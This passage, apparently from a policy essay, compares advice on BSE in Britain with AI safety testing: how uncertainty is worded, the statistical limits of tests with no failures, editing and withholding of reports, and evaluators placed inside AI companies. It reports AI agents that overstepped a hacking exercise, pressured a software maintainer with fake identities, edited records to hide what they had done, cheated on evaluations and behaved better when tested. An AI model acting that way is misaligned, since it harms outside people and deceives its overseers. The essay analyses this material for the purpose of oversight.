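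The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. AISI's staff also have a weaker incentive to please companies than the auditors, who depended on the plants for their income. The government pays AISI's staff, and they would keep their jobs if a developer stopped cooperating. But repeating some of the measurements would be just as useful in AI testing, and nobody would have to prove bias first.

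### The case for voluntary access

Defenders of voluntary access can point to results. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, while the EU AI Office did not have access, despite having a detailed law behind it. Developers have also given the institutes versions of models without safeguards, and they might have fought a regulator's demand for these in court. A company facing a legal demand may provide only what its lawyers say is required.

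The comparison over Mythos is a little unfair, because in April 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules and Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. Voluntary access has also failed to produce some things that the EU can demand, especially information about training. So far AISI has seen more of how models behave, but the AI Office has a stronger right to know how developers made them.

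A law could require developers to give notice of a new frontier model, allow a test before selling it in the country and provide a basic training record, while leaving deeper cooperation to agreement. A British law of this kind would not have obliged Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, which it was not offering in Britain. It could have covered Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could then have told the White House that it had a legal duty to let AISI test the model before selling it in Britain. The White House might have insisted anyway, and British customers would then have waited for the model.

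That wait could be damaging, but if a country with a small market asks for too much, developers may launch elsewhere first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also do more work that doesn't need privileged access, such as finding ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. Another interruption would then do less damage, and with less to lose, the institute might find it easier to write a blunt report. This work would not replace early testing of the most capable models, for which AISI would still need the developers' consent.

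## Writing the uncertainty into the assessment

Advisers with a clear question and good access still have to describe what their evidence leaves uncertain. The Southwood Working Party did this mostly with one word, calling the risk of BSE spreading to people "remote" in its February 1989 report. Many readers took this to mean something the group had not intended.

### What the authors meant by "remote"

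The BSE Inquiry found that when the Southwood Working Party called the risk to humans "remote", it meant that the risk was highly unlikely to come about but still called for reasonable precautions. Many readers thought the word meant that nobody needed to do anything more.

A careful reader could have found hints of the first meaning. The group had advised makers of baby food to leave out some offal, which would have been odd advice if the danger were negligible. It also warned that if it had misjudged the likelihoods, the implications would be "extremely serious". But it did not explain why babies needed protection and adults did not, so readers could conclude either that adults needed it too or that the baby food advice was overcautious.

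The group also left out most of what a reader would have needed to check its judgement. It based that judgement on the fact that scrapie did not appear to harm people. If it had set out this argument, anyone could have seen in May 1990 that the cat with BSE weakened the comparison with scrapie. Instead, officials could treat the case as relevant only to cats.

Readers also could not tell how little data the group had for this particular judgement. The group warned in general terms that evidence was scarce, but "remote" could have summed up decades of research rather than eight months of work by four people who did not specialise in these diseases.

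The group also assumed that other authorities were dealing with the dangers in their own fields, such as medicines made from cattle tissue. So "remote" described the risk that would remain once those authorities had acted. An official at one of them could easily have thought it described the existing risk and concluded that there was little need to act, even though the group was relying on the authorities to do so. The group needed a conditional safety statement, which calls something safe provided that named precautions work. The officials responsible for each precaution would then have known that the assessment depended on them.

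### How people read words for probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped to produce the estimate, meant that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour. He was surprised to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then informally polled the small group of colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and the odds they had had in mind ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. So a committee can agree on a word while its members disagree about the risk, and nobody knows whether Southwood's four members would have written down similar numbers.

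The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability below 10 per cent, and "very likely" means one above 90 per cent. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested these definitions on more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each one was meant to convey. Some could consult the table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range inside each sentence.

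People's estimates tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they had the table, so they overestimated the chance of events the panel called unlikely. Those who saw the numbers in the sentence came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better. The pattern was much the same across languages, which suggests that the problem is with verbal scales in general rather than with one translation.

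This result seems to contradict the BSE case. If people read "remote" the way Budescu's participants read "very unlikely", they should have thought the risk was larger than the group did. But readers of the Southwood report had to decide what to do, not just name a number as his participants did.

Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in 1999 that people can attach similar numbers to two phrases and still act on them differently. They asked participants whether a woman with migraine should try a new treatment. When doctors thought there was "some possibility" that it would help, about nine in ten participants recommended it. When the doctors thought this was "quite uncertain", only about a third did, although people put both phrases at roughly a 30 per cent chance. The first phrase makes people think about the treatment working, and the second makes them think about it failing. "Remote"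 likewise makes a reader think about the disease staying in cattle. "A small chance that BSE can kill people" might describe the same probability, but I doubt many ministers could have read it as a reason to relax.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people took the same phrase, such as "unlikely", to mean a higher probability when it described a more severe event. A report that uses the word for both a failed harvest and a fatal epidemic may therefore give readers two different impressions of the same odds.

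Most of these participants were members of the public or students who read only a few sentences. An official who has the whole report can also call its writers and ask what they meant. But Kent's colleagues were professionals, and they had not thought to ask one another.

### Numbers, ranges and reasons

British intelligence analysts now have a scale on which a "remote chance" is anything up to about 5 per cent. If the Southwood group had used "remote" in that sense, the word could have covered a one-in-20 chance that a disease in the national diet was fatal to people. Most readers would have thought that such a risk called for precautions.

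Even if the group had no basis for a figure like 5 per cent, it could have given a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Some participants also saw a range of 10 to 34 per cent, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Only the range showed that the true figure might be twice as high. The vague caveat also reduced trust more than the range did.

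Readers cannot tell from a range alone why it is wide. The IPCC therefore also rates its confidence in a finding, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A 5 per cent estimate based on decades of data will probably change little in the next year, but a 5 per cent guess could change after one experiment. Knowing which kind of estimate they have helps ministers decide whether to pay for the experiment.

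The table shows what each format could have added to the Southwood report. The figures in it are invented.

| Format | Possible wording in 1989 | How readers could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | The risk to people is remote. | They supply their own meaning. |
| Word with a number | The risk is remote (below 5 per cent). | They think the figure comes from data. |
| Range | Our estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent. | They remember the end that suits them. |
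| Confidence rating | We have low confidence in this estimate, because nobody has tested it directly. | They take "low confidence" to mean that the danger is doubtful. |
| Stated assumption | This holds only if regulators keep cattle tissue out of injected medicines. | They assume that somebody has checked. |
| Recorded dissent | One member puts the risk at 30 per cent, because BSE may behave differently from scrapie. | They give a fringe view the same weight as the rest. |

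These formats work best together, but if the group could have added only one, the assumption would probably have helped most. The officials who licensed medicines could have acted on it the next day, whereas a percentage would have left them unsure who should respond.

### Three years without a patient

When a disease is new, the statement "there is no evidence that it infects people" can be true but give the public almost no information. Its value depends on whether anyone would expect to see evidence yet if the disease did infect people.

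Take a committee that sees a 10 per cent chance that a cattle disease can infect people. The illness develops slowly, so even if it does infect them, there is only a 5 per cent chance that doctors will notice a case within three years. Three years then go by without one. There are two ways this could have happened. Either the disease infects people but no case has shown up yet, which had a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, or it does not infect people at all, which had a probability of 0.90. The chance that it infects people is now

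0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90) = 0.095, or 9.5 per cent.

The absence of patients has lowered the estimate by half a percentage point. To halve the estimate, the committee would have to wait until there was a 53 per cent chance that a case would have appeared by then. If that chance reached 90 per cent and there were still no patients, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent, and "no evidence" would then be a good reason for relief.

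Evidence from other species can arrive much sooner. Suppose that in the fourth year a cat catches the disease, and the committee thinks this three times as likely if the disease can infect people as if it cannot. Starting from 10 per cent for simplicity, the estimate rises to

(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90) = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

One cat should therefore affect the committee's view far more than three years in which people stayed healthy. The factor of three is a judgement. Members might reasonably argue for two or five, and the size of that factor is the right thing for them to argue about.

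An honest sentence for the first three years would be "We have seen no human cases, but we would not expect any yet even if people can catch BSE." It is hardly longer than the usual reassurance, and it prevents readers from mistaking the lack of cases for evidence of safety.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

AI testers can collect evidence much faster, but they face a similar problem when nothing goes wrong. Imagine that an institute gives a model 300 independent tests of a safeguard and the safeguard holds every time. A safeguard that failed 1 per cent of the time would still pass all 300 tests with a probability of

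0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 per cent.

By the usual 95 per cent standard, the institute can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. At a 1 per cent failure rate, a million requests of the same kind to the model would produce 10,000 failures.

The calculation treats the tests as independent, and they may not be. If the 300 tests were 30 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and the rewordings made no difference to the model, the institute would in effect have run ten tests. It could then rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

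A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is harder to assess. If it recognised four out of five of these tests and always behaved well when it did, only 60 of them would show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the limit would rise to about 5 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the institute would have learned nothing about how it behaves outside tests. More testing of the same kind cannot remove this doubt, so the institute has to state it separately from the margin of error.

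Zeros like these turn up in real assessments. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 security flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. The gap is clearly real, but if those flaws were a fair sample, zero out of 41 would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7 per cent, and an attacker can try many flaws.

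The same assessment shows how easily a model can score zero by chance. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time, so the testers could easily have reported that Kimi K3 never completed the attack.

Companies also report finding no failures in tests of their own products. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a September 2026 post by Anthropic staff, reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a Chinese competitor's model between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. According to its opening summary, the same attacks "did not succeed" against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The comparison may well be fair, but the summary does not give the number of attempts, which readers need to judge how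 strong the evidence is.

### Scientists who disagreed

The BSE Inquiry found that scientists who dissented from the official view met with derision and that the debate became polarised. Richard Lacey, the Leeds microbiologist, faced the worst derision. In 1990 the House of Commons Agriculture Committee accused him of drawing sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence.

Some of his conclusions were sensational. He warned that if the worst fears came true, Britain could lose a generation of people. vCJD has killed 178. But his more modest claim, that BSE might cross another species barrier, was right. Critics could attack the forecast and feel that they had dealt with the modest claim too. Officials who accepted the modest claim had another reason to keep quiet about it, because they risked seeming to endorse the forecast.

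A committee can separate such claims by writing down what the dissenter believes, why, and what evidence would settle the matter. In Lacey's case, officials might have recorded that he thought BSE could infect people, since it had already infected a cat, and that experiments on more species would test this. Ministers could have acted on that without taking a position on the death toll.

Recording dissent also prevents a committee's agreed wording from hiding it. If four members put a risk at 1 per cent and the fifth puts it at 50 per cent, a majority can honestly call the risk remote. Readers could not learn from that word, or from any single figure such as the average of about 11 per cent, that an expert who saw the same evidence thought the danger as likely as not. The fifth member may be wrong, and the four-to-one split is some evidence of that, but may also be the only member who has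 worked on the disease.

The main objection to recording dissent is that it can make a settled question look open, and industries have sometimes paid for dissent for that reason. An AI company that disliked a finding could probably get a well-qualified researcher to dispute it. Committees can reduce this risk by printing the dissenter's interests and the majority's reply next to the dissent. Omitting the dissent would protect a committee's authority for a while, but MAFF's experience suggests that the committee would lose that authority if the dissenter turned out to be right.

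### How AI bodies describe their doubts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, handled disagreement much better than the British government did over BSE. Computer Weekly described how the report treated jobs. Some experts expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation would greatly reduce employment and wages. The report presented both views as credible, concluded that it was too early for a definitive answer, and pointed to early evidence that junior posts in fields such as writing and translation were most at risk.

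They also explained why they were uncertain, which the Southwood group largely failed to do. In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, they attributed the uncertainty to "unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions and varied institutional responses". This is true, but it applies to almost any new technology. A finance minister would want to know roughly how many experts hold each view about jobs, and what each side expects to see in the employment figures by, say, 2028.

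AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of the institute's tests for a general audience. Greenberg wrote on the technology site Digit that AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and that no model in its tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. She did not say how many tests this covered or whether the models could have recognised that they were being tested.

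Not long after this reassurance, AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test of hacking skills. The incident shows why such a reassurance needs a date and a list of the models it covers. It does not show that the earlier one was false, because it involved a newer model.

AISI's later work also revealed uncertainty that ordinary margins of error leave out. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes a high score harder to interpret. It also found that letting models use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Any trend based on tests with a fixed limit on computing power therefore depends partly on where the testers set the limit. The joint assessment of Kimi K3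 sensibly stated the limit next to the result.

That assessment is the best of these examples in other ways too. AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary and said their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability had a wider margin than the others because it came from a single set of tasks. They also said that their simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms and was built with a way in. A company's security team could work out from this how far the result applied to its own network. One small flaw is that they repeatedly write "significantly below", which most people take to mean that a gap is large, while statisticians use it to mean that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

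#### CAISI's months and margins

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was "about 8 months" behind the best American models. It gave a range for the underlying scores but not for the lag. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, on CAISI's combined scale, and the leading American model scored 1,260. If American models made up the 460-point difference in roughly eight months, they improved by nearly 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points would change the lag by only about two weeks.

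The choice of tests matters far more. In DeepSeek's own results, its model is level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. CAISI also told readers about the discrepancy. Still, "about eight months on our tests, and about two on the developer's" would have been a better headline than a single number, because it shows that the disagreement is over which tests to use.

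CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has similar problems with its margins of error. Some of its charts show 95 per cent intervals and others show standard errors, which are only about half as wide. The captions identify which is which, but a reader who compares two charts at a glance will think some results are more certain than they are.

Even the wider margins reflect only some of the things that can change a score. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent, plus or minus 0.9, on a set of browser flaws. In its later assessment of Kimi K3, it reported a score of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same set. Both figures may be correct for their test conditions, but they differ by almost three times the stated margin. CAISI also noted that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without an instruction that the developer had recommended, although the margins on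 those scores were only about one percentage point.

CAISI also didn't put a number on "probably" when it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, probably the best of them at hacking and probably the hardest to hijack. American intelligence agencies use "probably" for a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent. CAISI may have meant the same, or it may have been 95 per cent sure and wanted to sound careful. Its draft guidance on benchmark tests has a section on analysing and reporting results, which would be a good place to define the word.

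### A sentence rewritten

The BSE Inquiry wanted advisers to give their reasons, identify what was uncertain and write so that a layperson could follow. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" than other open-weight models against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI system reading it will work for the attacker. Meeting the Inquiry's standard would change a lot about how that finding is written.

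In its summary, CAISI seems to make the same point in weaker words, writing that the model "appears potentially more robust" and comparing it only with the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. An official who read the summary and a journalist who read the later section could come away with different ideas of how strong the finding is and how widely it applies.

Using the details that CAISI gave elsewhere in its report, the sentence could become:

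> We think it likely (55 to 80 per cent) that GLM-5.2 is harder to hijack than the other open-weight models we tested. None of the publicly known attacks we tried succeeded. It also held out longer than those models against new attacks we generated automatically, though not as long as the closed American models. We have low confidence in the result for new attacks, because it comes from five runs on a single task. We tested the model on our own servers, and versions hosted by other companies may behave differently.

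The probability and the confidence rating are placeholders, since only CAISI's staff know how sure they were. They would also have to add any disagreement among themselves. The rest comes from the test descriptions, chart captions and technical appendix of the same document, so CAISI had already identified and published these doubts, but where few readers of the main finding would see them.

The new version is about six times as long, and a busy official may find that too much. For a one-page summary, CAISI could shorten it to "GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models we tested, but our hardest test covered only one task." This is only slightly longer than the original and, unlike "probably", lets the official see what to ask about next.

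## Editing, clearing and publishing the assessment

An assessment that states its doubts clearly can still be changed before publication, because other people usually review it first. In 1990, a SEAC paper lost some of its frankest sentences this way.

### The paper on the safety of beef

SEAC drafted the paper for the Chief Medical Officer. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone pick out two awkward admissions from it, quoting the text in the eleventh volume of the BSE Inquiry's report. The committee admitted that some edible offal not covered by the offal ban had on rare occasions shown low levels of infectivity. It also wrote that some people wanted an absolute guarantee that beef was safe, but that "no scientist is in a position to do that at present".

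The draft circulated in MAFF and the Department of Health for suggested amendments. The MAFF official who then forwarded the paper to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had been removed; these included both admissions.

The official may have been thinking partly of tone. SEAC had written of "some who insist on nothing less than an absolute guarantee", which sounds impatient with its critics, and an editor could reasonably have wanted something calmer. But the sentence about offal is dry, and an editor who objected only to tone would have had no reason to change it. The fact itself made it inflammatory, because readers would have asked why shops could still sell that offal.

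Van Zwanenberg and Millstone do not say whether SEAC's members objected to the cuts. If they agreed to the cuts, they share the blame, but readers of the final paper were no better informed. Ministers had less excuse for not knowing, because SEAC had told policy-makers in May 1990 that nobody could justify saying categorically that there was no risk to humans.

Anyone who compared the drafts could have spotted these cuts, but at least one doubt never reached a draft. In September 1989, while officials were preparing the offal ban, people at a MAFF meeting recognised that mechanically recovered meat might be dangerous. They also saw that acknowledging this could easily force them to concede that tissues outside the ban were dangerous too. According to the minutes, "It was agreed not to raise it".

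Officials could also ask scientists to reassure the public. Farmers Weekly's *Scientists pressured to proclaim British beef safe* (1998) summarised evidence to the inquiry that the government had pressed scientists to tell the public that beef was safe. David Tyrrell, who chaired SEAC from 1990 to 1995, said its specialists had received "a falsely reassuring picture" of how well the regulations worked. That picture may have mattered more than the pressure, since scientists who believed it would have been willing to reassure people anyway.

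### What publishing the advice would have changed

The BSE Inquiry wanted advisory committees' advice, and the reasoning behind it, to be public. Journalists could then have compared SEAC's advice to ministers with ministers' public statements.

A rule that SEAC must publish its final advice would not have kept the two admissions in the paper, because the departments amended it before it was final. The committee also needed to finish its text before the departments saw it. Officials could then have sent written comments, and SEAC could have published them with its replies. An official who wanted the offal sentence removed would have had to argue that it was wrong, since calling it "inflammatory" does not dispute its accuracy.

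But officials who expect their comments to be published may telephone instead, leaving no candid minutes for a later inquiry. Letting the committee finish first is the more robust rule because it still works if officials stop writing things down.

### Where an AI assessment can change

Companies often see an AI institute's findings before the public does. A developer can catch mistakes at this stage, such as a test of an outdated filter, but it can also dispute how the findings are worded. CAISI's agreements with developers are not public, so outsiders do not know what rights to comment they include.

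Someone may then remove details for security or commercial reasons. Because AISI keeps much of its work private, readers often cannot tell whether a gap in its public reports reflects a gap in its research. The parent department then decides whether to clear the assessment, and no law gives either institute a right to publish over its objections. AISI's directors have had a letter to the Prime Minister published, but a finding that embarrassed the Cabinet Office would be a harder test of their freedom to publish.

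Delaying an assessment can do as much damage as editing it. Customers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for four weeks before the results came out. AISI had a better reason to wait in August 2026, when it warned the code-sharing site GitHub about malicious activity there before publishing an account of it.

Some reports are never published. In August 2025, Wired described one such case at NIST, CAISI's parent body. At a security conference in October 2024, researchers attacked several AI systems in an exercise that NIST had helped to organise, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST wrote a report on the exercise but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that it was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, nobody had to order NIST to suppress the report, because officials guessed what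 their new superiors would dislike, much as MAFF's officials guessed what would hurt the beef trade.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose that an institute tests the safeguards on ten models, and that six hold and four fail. It publishes all six good results but only two of the bad ones. Readers then see safeguards holding in

6 / 8 = 0.75, or 75 per cent of cases,

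when the true figure is 60 per cent. An institute could prevent this by listing every assessment it completes, with a reason for each one it withholds. The list would be of little use to an attacker if it left out the findings.

### How AISI reported its own failure

In August 2026 AISI had to decide how much to reveal about a failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) described 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, an AI agent went outside its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity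 to make it look harmless.

The report is much franker than SEAC's edited paper. It names the models, unlike AISI's first published results. AISI admitted that it had left internet access open and had been too slow to rethink this as models improved. It also disclosed that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it. It said that it could not yet tell how far the agents had understood that their actions were real.

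Some of the wording still favours AISI. The opening correctly states that staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the discovery. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, so it discovered the activity through a general security alert that picked up unusual traffic. These details appear further down.

AISI also wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs had gone as intended. Across all seven models this is fair, since 112 of the 122 did. But Mythos 5 took part in only 43 runs, and nine of the ten bad runs were among them:

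9 / 43 = 0.21, or 21 per cent.

Mythos 5 therefore went outside its task in about one run in five. AISI published the numbers needed to calculate this rate, but not the rate itself. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere.

The report is only moderate evidence that AISI would publish any unwelcome finding. The maintainer who refused the malicious code and other outsiders had already seen it, so keeping quiet would have been risky. A finding known only to AISI and one company would be easier to withhold. But AISI also admitted that its instructions were faulty, which nobody outside could have forced it to do.

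AISI said it also intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, review the incident independently. The two were still settling what the review would cover. Meanwhile, AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, listed the changes AISI had promised alongside those it had made, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI was then able to resume most of its testing.

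### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, some private evaluators have worked inside AI companies. No government department clears their reports, but the company they are assessing can edit them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. So METR would study the material and publish its evidence and conclusions.

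Sizov (2026) reported in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look under the Hood* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

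OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work within agreed limits: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

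| Announced terms | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Set by the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Company's control over reports | No veto; redactions in preset categories | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
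| Freedom to discuss the limits | METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limitations of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

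An agreed scope can be useful, since a small team with six weeks may do better with one question than with ten. But it can also keep a doubt out of a report before anyone writes a draft, as happened at the MAFF meeting in 1989. Apollo Research's right to explain its limitations helps, because OpenAI has agreed to let it publish a sentence such as "the company would not let us examine this", though Apollo Research could still choose to leave that sentence out.

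#### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much redaction can remove. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

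That reason is believable, because a rival would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and the categories it had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower. The assessment may have begun under different terms. If Anthropic has the same right over later reports, its promise of narrow redactions means little.

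The subject of an assessment also affects how much a company wants to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The redactions in the November assessment hid the reasons for uncertainty more than the conclusions. METR explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers cannot judge whether another interpretation would fit the evidence better than METR's. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of SEAC's paper had no such list, and could not have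 known that anything was missing.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already cited banking when he promised the access in September. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

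Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but the point about independence still stands. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. But friendship and admiration can produce what James Kwak called cultural capture even without financial ties.

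Reviews have found bank examiners too deferential despite their legal authority. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to contradict their superiors. Examiners with doubts therefore faced pressure from both the banks and their own superiors.

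Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, described similar pressure. In 2012 she concluded that the bank lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her for refusing. The Fed denied that this was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial. By her account, her own colleagues wanted the softer wording, as happened with SEAC's paper.

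The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure is less clearly about deference. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The review linked this partly to a policy of lighter supervision, which came from the top of the Federal Reserve and not from examiners who had grown too close to the bank.

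American bank examiners' findings are also confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not have known about the 31 problems. But examiners can still make a bank act on a secret report. METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so if Anthropic redacts the important part of a report, METR has no other power to use.

Bank regulators regularly move the leaders of resident teams to other banks so that they don't become too attached to one. METR could also rotate its staff, since it has work at OpenAI to which it could move them. Rotation would not help much if the same people kept meeting socially.

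### Which secrets are legitimate

An institute should not publish a working method for getting a weapon recipe out of a chatbot. Before withholding a detail on security grounds, it should ask what a hostile reader could do with that detail that they could not do without it. If there is a specific answer, the institute can remove the detail and keep the finding. For example, it can leave out the description of an attack and still report that the safeguard failed within six hours.

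A demonstration at AISI in May 2026 is a harder case. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted described AISI's testers getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. The name could have directed attackers to a weak system, but the article also reported major gaps in every leading model AISI had tested, so attackers would have learned little from it. The omission also spared the company a very embarrassing headline. Safety is a good reason to withhold the name while the flaw remains open, but a much weaker one after the company has fixed it. Security redactions should therefore have a review date.

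To check whether secrecy is protecting a reputation, an institute can ask whether it would cut the same sentence from a report on a company it had no reason to please. CAISI named DeepSeek when it reported how easily attackers could hijack the company's models. Anyone can download those models, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies. If CAISI could safely publish that finding, it would struggle to justify withholding an equally general sentence about an American model on security grounds.

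SEAC's sentence about offal fails both tests. Shoppers could have used it to decide what to eat, with no risk of anyone using it to cause harm. The government would probably not have objected if SEAC had said the same about French offal.

Most statements of doubt pass the security test easily, but some could help an attacker. For example, an attacker who reads "We did not test requests in Welsh" learns which language to try. "We tested only a few languages" gives a minister nearly the same warning while helping an attacker much less.

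Commercial secrets fall somewhere between these cases. A company can fairly object if rivals could use a report to copy its training methods, but its objection is much weaker if they would learn only that one of its safeguards does not work.

The organisation that wants the secrecy should not be the only one to apply these tests. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. A reader with that access can tell the public whether the missing text would change the conclusions. Someone outside government with a security clearance could do the same for AISI, and report each year how many of the institute's redactions served only to protect a reputation.

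## Telling the public

On 16 May 1990, a few days after news broke of the cat with a disease like BSE, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The same day, the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, issued a statement vouching for the safety of British beef, which the Welsh Office sent to every health authority in Wales. A Welsh minister summarised the statement for MPs, saying that everyone could eat beef safely, "including patients in hospital" (Hansard, 1990).

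Both men seem to have believed what they were telling people. Most official statements about beef in these years were true, or at least defensible, but they left out things people needed to know.

### What the reassurances left out

Ministers and officials often said there was no evidence that BSE could infect people. This stayed true until the mid-1990s, but they did not add that human cases would take years to appear, so people learned very little from it.

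From November 1989, the case for eating beef depended partly on slaughterhouses obeying the offal ban. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) criticises some of the official reassurances that beef was safe for not mentioning this. People who heard them could easily conclude that BSE was harmless to humans, when officials meant only that the precautions should keep it out of food. If the public had known that the safety of beef depended partly on the ban, journalists might have discovered before SEAC did that slaughterhouses were not complying with it.

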